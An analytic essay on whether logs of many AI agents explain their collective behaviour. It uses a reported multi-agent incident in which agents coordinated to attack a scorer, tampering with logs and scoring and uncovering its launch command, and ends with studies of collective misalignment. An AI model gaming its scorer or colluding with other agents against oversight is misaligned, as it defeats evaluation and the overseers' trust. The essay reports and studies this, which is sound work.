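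Restricted access mattered most for questions about causes. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model on which most of the attacking agents ran, so the investigators could not restart an agent from the middle of its transcript to see whether a different message would have stopped it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had said before the investigation that a thorough one would need, among other things, the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. The investigators eventually got nearly complete transcripts for one week and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model, and the origins of the behaviour in training were outside their scope.

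The dispensability claim assumes a complete record, so only the problems of volume bear directly on it. A defender of the claim can fairly say that nobody expected 285 transcripts, with most of the activity missing, to explain the attack. That defence does not cover the analysis that the investigators had on file and never read.

### The dispute over independence

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI dictated the terms of the investigation and limited it to the week of the attack, although the episode lasted about two months. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published text, and it allowed the investigators to quote only thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning, although their private report included more than a hundred. A company that decides which events investigators examine can influence their conclusions without changing any evidence.

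Wijk and colleagues addressed part of this criticism in the report. They took no payment apart from the free computation. They state that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside researchers in future affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their substantive claims. They consider OpenAI's cooperation an excellent precedent.

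The statement about redactions gives readers some protection against a hidden change to the findings, but it cannot cover events the investigators never saw, and readers cannot tell which judgement calls the worry affected. However, OpenAI twice invited the investigators back after their drafts described gaps in the data, and the additional transcripts led to their most important discoveries. The report is therefore better evidence of what the agents did that week than of how the behaviour began, how far it spread or how well OpenAI handled it.

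### An individualist reading

The case of "PHASEONE" strongly supports explaining a group's behavior through the actions of its individual members. The investigators misunderstood the messages containing the word as long as they took it for a phase of a collective project. They made progress when they identified two agents, read what each had written, and followed the coordinator's assignments to their recipients. The investigators say they relied heavily on tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

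The investigators' history of mailboxes comes close to what Watkins called a rock-bottom explanation, because it traces what looks like a group norm to a few agents that each had a practical reason to adopt it. On the evening of July 9, an agent created a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had trouble with the number of entries at the top level of the board, so it made its own folder, apparently without having seen the first, and told the others. A few minutes later, it tried to leave a message in another agent's mailbox, found none, and posted in the usual place. The other agent began using the second agent's mailbox about five hours after that. Later the same day, an agent looked at a newly created mailbox and copied the idea, noting in its reasoning that its own folder might be shorter to read than the whole board.

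Even the agents' loyalty to the group can be described in terms of what individual agents thought and did. One agent had promised to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its own task, and reasoned "We should obey collective". It then tried to postpone the experiment by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent weighed its remaining budget against the benefit to the others and its own poor chances, and decided to go ahead, although the investigators could not confirm that it did. This explanation uses only the two agents' attitudes and actions, and "the collective" appears only as something they refer to.

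### A reading in terms of the group

The report's main conclusions are about workstreams, conventions and what "the board" believed, attempted and achieved. David Rein of METR, who did not take part in the investigation, went further and called the agents a "complex mini-society of AIs", according to Mother Jones.

Some of this language is easy to replace. "The board believed that the scorer would read transcripts" could mean that most of the agents believed it. The investigators used analysis agents to examine the 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. They found signs that 97 were interested in the scorer and 21 wanted to help others, but they did not have time to check these labels carefully. An individualist can accept an explanation based on such typical motives, because Watkins allowed individuals to remain anonymous.

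Joint achievements are harder to describe as the work of individual agents. An agent stopped running once it had submitted its answer, so it could not learn from how the scorer treated that answer. One agent proposed a project in which finishing agents would leave behind a source of information for the others. Several short-lived agents tried this, with limited success. The coordinator later put other agents in charge of the project and told them to recruit volunteers close to the end of their budgets. One volunteer, with help from at least half a dozen agents, revealed part of the command that started the scorer. None of these agents could have completed the project alone. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability could not have matched some of what the agents achieved together.

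An individualist can accept all this and say that the achievement consists of the contributions just listed. That is a good reply for this project, because the investigators traced its main steps through named agents, but they did not do this for most of the other projects. They had an analysis agent sort the board's work into 56 categories and a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assign messages to them. Then they combined the categories into broader groups. They merged two of these, tampering with logs and tampering with the scorer, because the model could not reliably tell them apart. The investigators did the classification at the last minute and had no chance to check exactly how much context the model had received for each message.

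The claims about the group are therefore less well checked than many of the links between individual agents, and a critic might treat them as rough labels that closer reading would replace. But the investigators had no other way to describe most of the activity. Even the history of mailboxes names only the first few agents to use them. By July 13, the board contained about 19,500 mailbox messages, and for nearly all of them the report gives only that total and notes that the convention had spread.

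## Does a record explain anything if nobody has read it?

When Wijk and colleagues finished their investigation, they had analysis on file that none of them had read. Whether that analysis explains anything depends on what counts as an explanation, and philosophers of science disagree. Some regard an explanation as a fact in the world, while others think something is an explanation only if someone grasps it.

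A larger version of the workshop example can test these views. The company gives its 2,000 sub-agents €3 million for a year of events, and they spend €3.3 million. Suppose two things together caused the overspend. The orchestrator allowed each sub-agent to spend up to €1,800, a total of €3.6 million, because it expected them to average €1,500. Then one sub-agent wrongly told others that unspent money would lapse. The claim spread, and average spending rose to €1,650.

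If each transcript is 300,000 tokens long, the sub-agents' log is 600 million tokens, and one person would need almost 16 working years to read it. Perhaps nobody opens it. Alternatively, the company might hire 1,000 people to read two transcripts each, which would take them about 32 hours, and have one of them also read the orchestrator's. Or a judge model might read everything and report that the agents overspent because a false notice about expiring funds spread among them, and the finance director might read only that sentence.

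### Railton's ideal explanatory text

According to the dominant account in mid-twentieth-century philosophy of science, explaining an event means deducing it from laws and earlier conditions. But people accept many explanations that state no laws, such as that a Geiger counter is clicking because the rock beside it contains uranium. Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, proposed that such remarks explain by conveying part of a much larger account, which he called the ideal explanatory text.

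The ideal text for an event with causes would describe every link in the causal network that led to it, the mechanisms at work and the derivation of every law involved. It would cover every level, from the smallest parts to the large-scale patterns that depend on them, and it might be infinitely long. A remark carries explanatory information if it would help someone who understands its terms but doesn't know the ideal text answer questions about that text correctly. The remark about uranium helps answer one important question and a physics textbook helps answer many more, so explanations differ in how much explanatory information they carry.

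Railton considers the objection that an ideal is preposterous if nobody has ever tried to attain it. He replies that scientists aim to be able to produce any part of the ideal text, which does not require anyone to write all of it. He adds that they divide the work, so a cosmologist may study how a chemist's reagents came into being even if the chemist does not care. He also accepts an awkward consequence of his account, that someone who says only that the ideal text contains more than a hundred words has conveyed a very small amount of explanatory information.

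Even a complete log is only raw material for an ideal text, because it lists events without showing which of them mattered. A transcript may show that a sub-agent read the notice at 10:14 and paid its full €1,800 at 10:20, but not what it would have paid without the notice. The company could find out by rerunning the agent without it, but the result would belong to the ideal text, not the log. Railton also thinks that learning how stable an outcome is helps explain it. For example, an account of the First World War might imply that a world war would have come even without the bomb in Sarajevo. Similarly, if agents with €1,800 limits would have overspent whatever messages they read, the notice explains little, however many transcripts contain it.

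The log usually leaves out probabilities too. Railton developed his account for chance events such as radioactive decay. In one of his examples, a herbicide leaves a weed with a 5% chance of surviving for 24 hours, and the weed survives. The explanation is that it had this chance and the chance came up, and there is no further reason why it lived rather than died. Software often picks a language model's next token by a weighted lottery, so if a sub-agent had a 5% chance of choosing an expensive caterer, that figure is part of the explanation of its choice. The transcript shows the choice, but someone would need the weights to work out the 5%. (Computed numbers normally decide the lottery, so it is not chance in Railton's strict sense, but few logs record those numbers either.)

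A longer log doesn't necessarily explain more. Railton distinguishes the amount of signal in a message from what the message reveals about the ideal text. He points out that a television test pattern can take a lot of signal to transmit but mean almost nothing.

On this account, a statement can carry explanatory information even if nobody recognises it, so the unopened log may contain plenty. Railton holds that we understand an event to the extent that we can, at least in principle, produce its ideal text. This standard is close to derivability and does not require possession, so it matters little whether the log is unopened or divided among readers. The judge model's sentence, if true, explains in the same modest way as the remark about uranium. It also adds the claim, which is not in the log, that the notice made a difference. However, defenders of the dispensability claim cannot simply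 adopt Railton's ideal, because his text includes large-scale patterns as well as the individual agents.

### Explanations as facts and explanations as understanding

Some philosophers hold that what counts as an explanation depends entirely on the interests of the people asking. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, report that Wesley Salmon thought Railton's ideal text could supply the objective standard of relevance this approach lacks. Salmon held that an event's explanation is whatever brought it about. Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, quotes Salmon's view that explanations of nonhuman facts "exist whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them".

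Craver defends this position by separating four uses of the word "explain". His example is the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell. A lecturer, Jon, explains it to his class, a set of equations explains it, and a representation in Jon's mind explains it. In the fourth sense, the flow of sodium and potassium ions explains it, and would do so even if no mind had ever existed. Craver argues that we need this last sense to make straightforward claims, for example that some phenomena have explanations even though they are too complex for us ever to understand.

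In Salmon's sense, the limits, the notice and the payments explain the overspend, and they would do so even if the company deleted every transcript. The log is a text about these events, whether or not anyone reads it. Craver requires an explanatory text to include all and only the relevant factors. A complete log fails this requirement because it also includes thousands of failed searches and routine confirmations. Craver also distinguishes explaining a phenomenon from describing it. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that accurately described changes in the conductance of a nerve cell's membrane but did not explain how the membrane produces them. A table of the company's monthly spending would likewise describe the overspend without explaining it.

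Other philosophers deny that facts alone can be explanations. Craver's main opponents here, William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, hold that explaining is essentially something a mind does, using representations of mechanisms rather than the mechanisms themselves. Alisa Bokulich goes further in *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation* (2016), arguing that we explain, in the first instance, a particular representation of a phenomenon within a particular research programme. The director may ask why the year went over budget, or why halls cost more than lunches. Both questions concern the same payments, but they need different answers.

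Craver replies that grasping an account cannot be enough. If Jon told his students that black holes inside the cell produce the action potential, they could follow the lecture perfectly and still have only the illusion of understanding, because the claim is false. Craver's opponents can agree that facts decide whether an account is correct, but insist that facts nobody grasps leave everyone as puzzled as before. Michael Strevens combined the two points in 2013, arguing that understanding a phenomenon means grasping a correct explanation of it. Much of the disagreement is then about whether to use the word "explanation" for the correct account or for someone's grasp of it.

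It is harder to say how much someone must grasp. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks suggested in 2005 that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. By a similar test, a director who understood the overspend would see at once that a limit of €1,500 per agent would have prevented it, because 2,000 agents could then have spent at most €3 million. A director who had read only about the notice would not know this.

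Salmon's view therefore gives the same answer for all three ways of handling the log, because reading it doesn't change what caused the overspend. This supports a claim close to determination but does not establish derivability, since Craver explicitly allows for explanations too complex for us ever to understand. If explaining requires grasp, the company has no explanation without possession, which it lacks while the log is unopened.

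### Surveyability and the four-colour theorem

Mathematicians met a version of this problem in 1976. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of 1,936 arrangements of regions. Their computer program then checked that a smallest counterexample could not contain any of them. The calculations were too long for anyone to check by hand.

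*Revisiting ‘The New 4CT Problem’* describes a traditional view on which a proof provides certain knowledge that does not depend on experience, and is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through the whole argument and check it. In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko used Appel and Haken's work to challenge this view. According to the lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind*, he argued that anyone who accepts the result as a theorem has to change the meaning of "proof". He also concluded that mathematicians can know the theorem only through experience, because they rely on a computer and its program being reliable. He compared them to imaginary Martians who accept results too long for them to check because a genius called Simon vouches for them. Secco and Pereira (2017) examine how the debate that followed came to involve Ludwig Wittgenstein's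 distinction between proofs and experiments.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability is not part of what makes an argument a proof. People need it to check that they have a proof, and the computer gave them another way to check. By the same reasoning, the company's log and weights could contain everything needed to derive the cause of the overspend, even if nobody could survey them.

Tyler Burge gave a different reply in 1998. He distinguishes justification, which consists of reasons a person can cite, from entitlement, which a person can have without being able to cite reasons, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* explains. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, agree with Burge that Appel and Haken gained knowledge independent of experience, because their program automated ordinary human mathematical reasoning.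 They argue that this reply is harder to extend to language models, whose workings are opaque. But if a program that automates human proof-checking approves a model's proof, people can have such knowledge even though they can survey neither the model nor the proof.

Much of this dispute doesn't apply to logs, because nobody expects to know a company's spending without experience. But the change in the kind of evidence people have does carry over. Someone who reads the transcripts has evidence about the agents. The finance director has only a sentence from a judge model, and needs evidence that the model is reliable, much as the Martians do with Simon. Duede and Davey's remedy would help with part of that sentence, since a short program can add up the payments and confirm that they come to €3.3 million. But no comparable program can confirm that the notice caused the overspend, because no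 fixed rules determine which of 600 million tokens made a difference.

The comparison with proofs also shows why dividing the log among readers may not work. Mathematicians can divide a long proof among many people because each step follows by rule from stated earlier steps, so a reader can approve one portion without seeing the rest. If every portion is valid and the portions fit together, the theorem is proved. In the log, each payment was within its limit, so a reader who finds two sub-agents' payments in order has not confirmed any comparable step in an explanation of the overspend.

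A surveyable record is one from which a human reader could derive the answer, so surveyability is a stricter form of derivability. Surveyability does not imply possession, because people may never open the record. Even someone who spent 16 years reading all 2,000 transcripts in the larger example might remember too little of the early ones to connect them with the late ones.

### Epistemic opacity

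Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines epistemic opacity relative to a person and a time. A process is opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know every element relevant to knowing the process. It is essentially opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible to know every such element. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, in which the steps between a model and its output are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow.

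Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss objected that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. They asked readers to imagine a future computer that calculates every state instantly. Manfred Stöckler argued that people could in principle work out anything in a simulation without computers. Humphreys calls such suggestions "a philosophical fantasy". A weather model that takes a million years to run cannot predict the weather, and he thinks philosophers of science should ask what people can do in practice. He still accepts in-principle arguments for some purposes, such as showing that a certain kind of knowledge is impossible.

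By his definition, the overspend is opaque to everyone at the company as long as nobody has opened the log. Whether it is essentially opaque is less clear, because anyone can read any passage of the log, and the only obstacle is the time it takes to read them all. One person could read the agents' output from the Bun port in about 18 years, well within a career, but the July transcripts might take a century. If a limited lifespan is part of human nature, the July record is essentially opaque to any single person. Otherwise, it is merely very long. The computation inside a language model is closer to what Humphreys had in mind, because it takes billions of arithmetical steps per token, most of which mean nothing to a human reader.

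The definition also covers only relevant elements, so a person who knew about the limits and the notice might not need the other 600 million tokens. But to be sure of that, they would have to know that nothing else in the log mattered, and they have not read the rest of it.

Humphreys sees a parallel with research divided among scientists, none of whom understands the whole, but he says the sources of opacity are very different. If 1,000 people divide the log among themselves, somebody knows each passage, but the whole is still opaque to each of them. If a judge model reads the log, its computation adds a second opaque process, and the director cannot follow how the model got from the transcripts to the sentence it wrote.

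Opacity means that a particular person does not have the full answer at a particular time, and essential opacity means that nobody with the same limits could completely derive it. A reader with a longer life or a better memory might still be able to. Whether the answer can be derived therefore depends on the reader's limits as well as on the material and methods available.

Humphreys also quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagines a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asks how anyone could recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Even someone who lived long enough to read every line would need concepts for the patterns that the lines form.

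### Hardwig on knowledge from other people

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never examined the evidence. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that such beliefs can be rational, because a person can have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe the claim. This chain of reasons can run through more people, but it has to end with someone who has the evidence.

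One could object that B's trust in a competent expert is itself evidence for the claim. Hardwig replies that if expert A has evidence for the claim and expert C has evidence against it, only A's evidence counts against C's, and B's trust in A adds nothing. He adds that his other conclusions require only that B's reasons depend on A's.

Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. The team then split into five groups in different regions to analyse more than two million photographs, and found 47 events of the kind they were looking for. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig suggests that either individuals can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence for it, or the community knows it and each member may say only "we know".

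Hardwig points out that the second option conflicts with the individualism of most theories of knowledge. But someone could reject that individualism, which concerns who knows things, and keep Watkins's, which concerns what explains social events. In *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science* (2023), Uygun Tunç tries to avoid the conflict by proposing an account in which individual experts can know what a collaboration has found without relying solely on their colleagues' word.

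Until someone reads the log, the chain has no A. A manager who says the explanation is in the logs is relying on evidence nobody has examined, so she does not know the cause of the overspend, even vicariously. She may have good reason to think someone could find it, which would support derivability.

With 1,000 readers, plenty of people can fill A's place, but there may be nobody to combine what they know. In Hardwig's schematic version of the physics case, one person knows one fact, another knows a second, and others draw conclusions from what they report. The physicists had a shared question, pooled their counts and met to argue about the analysis. The company could work out its total spending in the same way, if every reader reported two payments and a coordinator added them up. The cause is harder to establish. Many readers may have seen the notice, and one has seen the orchestrator's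 prediction, but someone has to connect the two. If nobody does, even "we know" is false, because the readers together have the evidence but have not worked out the answer.

When a judge model reads the log, it is unclear whether the chain ends with someone who has the evidence. Hardwig describes an expert as someone who has conducted a "sustained, prolonged, and systematic" inquiry. If a model can be an expert in this sense, it has the explanation, and the director may know it vicariously. If a model is an instrument, nobody has the explanation, and the director relies on the model much as she would on a thermometer. Either way, she needs grounds for trusting it, such as measured error rates.

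Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who may be lying, have a stake in the outcome or be covering for peers. He thinks such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the arguments themselves. The July investigators had such a reason to distrust GPT-5.6 Sol because it had played a part in the attack. Where they checked its evidence themselves, they did not have to take its word. For much of the remaining analysis, they were in the finance director's position.

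## Are short descriptions of a long record about individuals or about the group?

In the larger workshop example, the finance director reads one sentence about a log of 600 million tokens. Anyone who wants to understand a record that long has to rely on a summary that omits nearly all of it, and two writers might keep different details. One might report that sub-agents that read a false notice spent more than the others. Another might report that the group believed its money would lapse and hurried to spend it. The first report describes individual agents and a message they received, while the second treats 2,000 sub-agents as a single agent with a belief and an aim. If every good short account had to treat the group that way, people who depend on summaries would need explanations in terms of the group.

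### When a short description fits a real pattern

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposes a test for whether a pattern is really in the data or only in the eye of the reader. His simplest example is a picture made of 900 dots, with blocks of ten black dots alternating with blocks of ten white ones, except that a computer has changed some dots at random. Someone can send the picture dot by dot, which takes 900 bits. Or they can send the rule for the blocks and a list of exceptions. If a share *p* of the dots are exceptions, an efficient list takes about

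900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)]

bits. With 1% exceptions the list takes about 73 bits, and with 25% about 730. With 50% it takes all 900, so adding the rule only makes the message longer, and the picture no longer contains that pattern.

On this test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". An unopened log can therefore contain real patterns. The method of description also has to work for any data of that size. Naming a picture "F" doesn't count as a shorter description, because a system with a name for every possible 900-dot picture would need names 900 bits long.

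Short descriptions can save a lot of work. Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on, and every other cell turns off. Mathematicians have shown that a large enough arrangement of cells could work as a computer, and so could play chess. An observer who applied the rule to trillions of cells would predict each one correctly but might never notice the chess. If the observer recognised the game, they could predict the next move by looking for a good one, with some risk of error.

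Ten years earlier, in *True Believers*, Dennett had imagined Martians who could predict the movement of every particle on Earth without thinking of people as having beliefs. They would foresee the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes to phone in an order for 500 shares. But they would miss a real pattern if they did not see that many other movements would have placed the same order.

Both observers know every detail but lack a concept for the pattern, which is the problem Weinberg raised about the mountain of computer tape. This does little to support the idea of group agents, because the pattern they miss belongs to a single chess player or stockbroker. Similarly, a reader who knew every token of the workshop log might miss that one sub-agent was trying to save money.

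Dennett also allows that two different patterns can be equally real. One person may use a simple rule and accept many errors, while another uses a complicated rule and makes fewer. Both do better than chance, and the choice of rule depends on how much effort a person can make and how serious an error would be. A summary about individuals and a summary about the group could therefore both describe real patterns in the same log.

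### Shortening a record without a group agent

Suppose that half of the company's 2,000 sub-agents read the notice and spent their full €1,800 each, while the rest spent an average of €1,500. The total is €3.3 million, as before. Five one-sentence summaries of the log are possible.

| Summary | What it describes | What would show that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents spent €1,650 each on average | An average over individuals | Payments with a different average |
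| Sub-agents that read the notice spent €300 more than the others | Typical conduct of individuals | Equal spending by readers and non-readers |
| Twelve sub-agents passed the notice to most of its readers | A network of messages | Most readers getting the notice from somewhere else |
| The orchestrator set limits that together exceeded the budget | What an agent did in its role | Limits that add up to €3 million or less |
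| The group believed its money would lapse and tried to use it up | A group agent | Other sub-agents spending no more when some drop out |

Only the last of these summaries requires a group agent. The others leave out almost every detail about individuals but still describe what individuals did, how they were connected or what positions they held. Watkins could accept such anonymous descriptions. The workstream categories from the July 2026 investigation can likewise be read as sorting individual agents' messages by subject.

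A role such as orchestrator makes sense only within an organisation, as a holist might point out, so some of these summaries do refer to the group. But a role can depend on a group without the group having beliefs, just as a goalkeeper's position depends on a team.

The last column shows what the group-agent summary adds. If the group was trying to use up its money, it should adjust when something gets in the way. Suppose that 100 sub-agents crash before they pay. The remaining sub-agents should then find extra things to buy. If they only spend up to their own limits, the group-agent summary's prediction is wrong, and the summary about the notice is better.

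### Three consistent agents and an inconsistent majority

Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argue that some groups need beliefs of their own because their members' judgements do not always combine into a consistent set. Moen's *Redundant Group Agency* sets out their central example, the discursive dilemma, before arguing against their conclusion. The dilemma can arise with only three members and three propositions. For example, three sub-agents might have to judge whether a hall is large enough, whether it is free on the right day, and whether it is suitable, meaning both large enough and free.

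| | Large enough | Free on the day | Suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sub-agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Sub-agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each sub-agent is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A group that has to act on its judgements needs a way to avoid this inconsistency. Under a premise-based procedure, the members vote on the two conditions and the software draws the conclusion, so the group books the hall. Under a conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on whether the hall is suitable, so the group turns it down.

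List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can accept every combination of consistent individual judgements, count all members equally, decide each proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone, and always give complete and consistent results. The premise-based procedure gives up the third requirement, because it derives the group's judgement on suitability from the votes on size and date.

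The group's attitudes therefore depend on those of its members, but there is no simple mapping between them. Suppose that C changes its mind and agrees with B that the hall is large enough but not free. One member still thinks the hall suitable and two still think it unsuitable. But a majority now thinks the hall is not free, so the group rejects it under the premise-based procedure. Predicting the group's decision requires knowing the procedure and the members' judgements on all the propositions, not just how many members think the hall suitable.

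The dependence also allows many combinations of individual judgements to produce the same group judgement. Each member can hold any of four consistent sets of judgements, which gives 64 combinations for three members. Under the premise-based procedure, the group accepts the hall in 16 of these, including six in which most members think it unsuitable. An outsider can predict what the group will do from its own judgements, which are always consistent, without knowing which of the 16 has occurred. List and Pettit compare this with predicting a person's behaviour from beliefs rather than neurons. They credit such a group with a "surprising degree of autonomy".

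As the example shows, a summary that only counts opinions can fail to explain a group's decision. "Two of the three sub-agents considered the hall unsuitable" would be accurate, but would leave the reader wondering why they booked it. The summary can easily explain this by adding that the sub-agents voted separately on size and date, and the software combined the results. For a single decision, the votes and this rule fully explain the outcome, and saying that the group believed the hall suitable adds nothing. Describing what the group believed becomes more useful when a reader has to follow thousands of decisions by many such groups and does not need to know how each vote went.

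### Members who know how the votes will count

Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, accepts the mathematics but denies that it gives the group a mind of its own. He holds, on grounds of parsimony, that we should ascribe no more mentality to something than we need to understand its behaviour. If the members' beliefs, preferences and interactions explain the outcome, we do not need to ascribe beliefs to the group as well.

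Someone has to decide what the members vote on, and that choice can settle the result. If B sets the agenda and wants to avoid an unsuitable hall, it can call a single vote on whether the hall is suitable. The vote then goes against the hall because B chose a procedure that would produce that result, not because a group mind reflected on its members' views.

Ordinary members can also influence the outcome by voting against their own beliefs. Under the premise-based procedure, B's honest vote that the hall is large enough helps the group reach a conclusion that B rejects. If B cares most about the conclusion, it can vote that the hall is too small. Only A then votes that the hall is large enough, and the group turns it down. If B votes honestly knowing the consequences, Moen infers that B cares more about getting the group to accept its view on size than about the conclusion. In his analysis,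 once members vote strategically, their preferences determine the result under either procedure. He relies on proofs from the 1970s by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite that every non-dictatorial voting rule with three or more possible outcomes gives someone an opportunity to benefit from voting dishonestly. He also relies on a later extension to judgements by Franz Dietrich and List.

Strategic voting can also make the group hard to understand as an agent. Suppose all three sub-agents can see that the hall is large enough, but B and C are determined not to book it and do not know how the others will vote. To be safe, both vote that it is too small. The group then officially holds a belief that every member knows to be false. Someone who treated the group as a reasonable agent with access to its members' evidence would expect the opposite judgement, and would need to know what B and C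 wanted to explain the actual one.

Moen argues that List and Pettit's comparison with neurons fails here because neurons do not vote strategically. He does not object to calling groups agents for brevity, or to models in which states bargain with one another. He calls the group agent in such models a useful fiction. Pettit argued in 2014 that if treating a group as an agent reliably explains what it does, its agency is not fictional. Moen replies that reliable explanation is not enough if the members control what the group decides.

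Moen's argument is strong against the claim that the dilemma forces us to accept group minds, but some of it depends on how much the members know and want. A sub-agent may vote honestly because its instructions require honesty, without any preference for winning the vote on size. If all three do so, the procedure does make the difference between booking the hall and rejecting it. An individualist can still explain the outcome by the honest votes and the engineer's choice of procedure, so individualism does not need Moen's claim about preferences. For AI agents, investigators can check which explanation is right. B's chain of thought may show it planning its vote, and rerunning B under the other procedure would show whether its answers change.

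Moen and Dennett also measure simplicity differently. Moen prefers explanations that posit fewer minds, even if they are longer. Dennett compares descriptions by their length and how well they predict. A summary that treats the group as an agent can therefore do well on Dennett's test and still be a fiction by Moen's standard.

### What experiments with groups of models require

Recent experiments have tested whether groups of language models show effects that would not appear in a model working alone. Interactions between individual models could produce such effects, so they don't necessarily favour an explanation in terms of the group.

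In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), ten agents each name a whole number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. The agents learn only whether the sum was too high or too low, not what the others guessed or how many agents there are. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding 5, the sum rises by 50 and may overshoot, so they do better when some adjust and others hold back. Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. The second added a personality, and the third added both a personality and an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

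He looked for synergy, which is information that several things provide only together. If two switches are each on or off at random, knowing the position of one says nothing about whether they match, while knowing both settles it. One of his tests computes

*S* = I(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

where *V* is the group's error, *X*ₖ is agent *k*'s guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive *S* means that the group's error in one round predicts its error in the next better than the agents' guesses do when each is taken separately and the results are added up.

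When each group was tested separately for synergy, about 3.5% had a p-value below the usual 5% threshold, fewer than chance alone would produce on average. The evidence for synergy comes from pooling the groups, which gives a combined result that is extremely unlikely to be due to chance. Only the groups told to think about others settled into stable, predictable behaviour. In those groups, a third agent's guess added almost no information to that of the best pair, and Riedl concludes that alignment between pairs, not a more complex structure, kept the groups stable. These groups did not find the hidden number significantly more often than the others. Across the experiment, synergy predicted success only in combination with redundancy, the information that agents shared.

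Riedl describes the instruction as turning a collection of individuals into a collective, but his measure doesn't require a group-level explanation. The group's error is the sum of the guesses minus the target, so anyone who has all ten guesses and the target can calculate it. The ten guesses together must predict the next error at least as well as their sum does. A positive *S* means that someone who studies the agents one by one will miss something, which is a reason to study them together. Riedl calls synergy a structural property and warns against reading sophisticated cognition into it.

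The effect of group size is easier to see in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), published in PNAS on August 18, 2026. The study found that interaction can strengthen a model's bias, create a new one or reverse it. In the experiment, as described in the 2025 preprint, two agents at a time are picked at random from a population, and each chooses one of two words. They gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't, and each remembers only its last five encounters. Flint and colleagues tested four models on eleven pairs of words, with all the agents in a population running on the same model.

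A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% across four increasingly large populations. In a small population, chance events early in a run often decide the outcome. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, every run that reached agreement ended with the same word. A large population can therefore be easier to summarise than a small one, because a reader doesn't need to know who met whom.

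Group size is a fact about the population, and explaining its choice of word by its size might look like one of Watkins's half-way explanations. But Flint and colleagues also derive the result from the agents. With two words and five remembered encounters, an agent's memory can be in only 1,365 states. For each state, they extracted the model's probability of choosing each word. They then calculated how a very large population would change:

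d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Here *x*ₖ is the share of agents in memory state *k*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the chance that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting one in state *j*. The equation has terms for the agents' dispositions and the way they meet, but none for a belief or aim of the population. The study therefore shows that it is enough to examine how agents interact and in what numbers, but not to test one agent alone. The derivation was feasible because the agents' memories were small enough to list every state, which nobody could do for an agent whose transcript runs to 300,000 tokens.

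Sometimes a much shorter description is possible. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) uses an S-shaped curve and two numbers to describe how opinions change in groups of 20 to 500 agents. One number measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and the other measures their bias towards an opinion. In three models, the pull of the majority stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew, while the bias tended to shrink, so larger groups were probably at least as easy to mislead as smaller ones. Although the two numbers summarise hundreds of agents, both describe how an individual responds to an average.

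### Testing whether many agents act as one

The experiments above do not test for group agents, since a population can always settle on the same word without pursuing a goal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a definition that would make such a test possible. It compares a detailed causal model of the members with a simpler one that treats the whole group as a single decision-maker pursuing a goal. The group counts as a collective agent if the simpler model correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the members or their surroundings. The definition is about behaviour and does not require the group to have anything like a mind.

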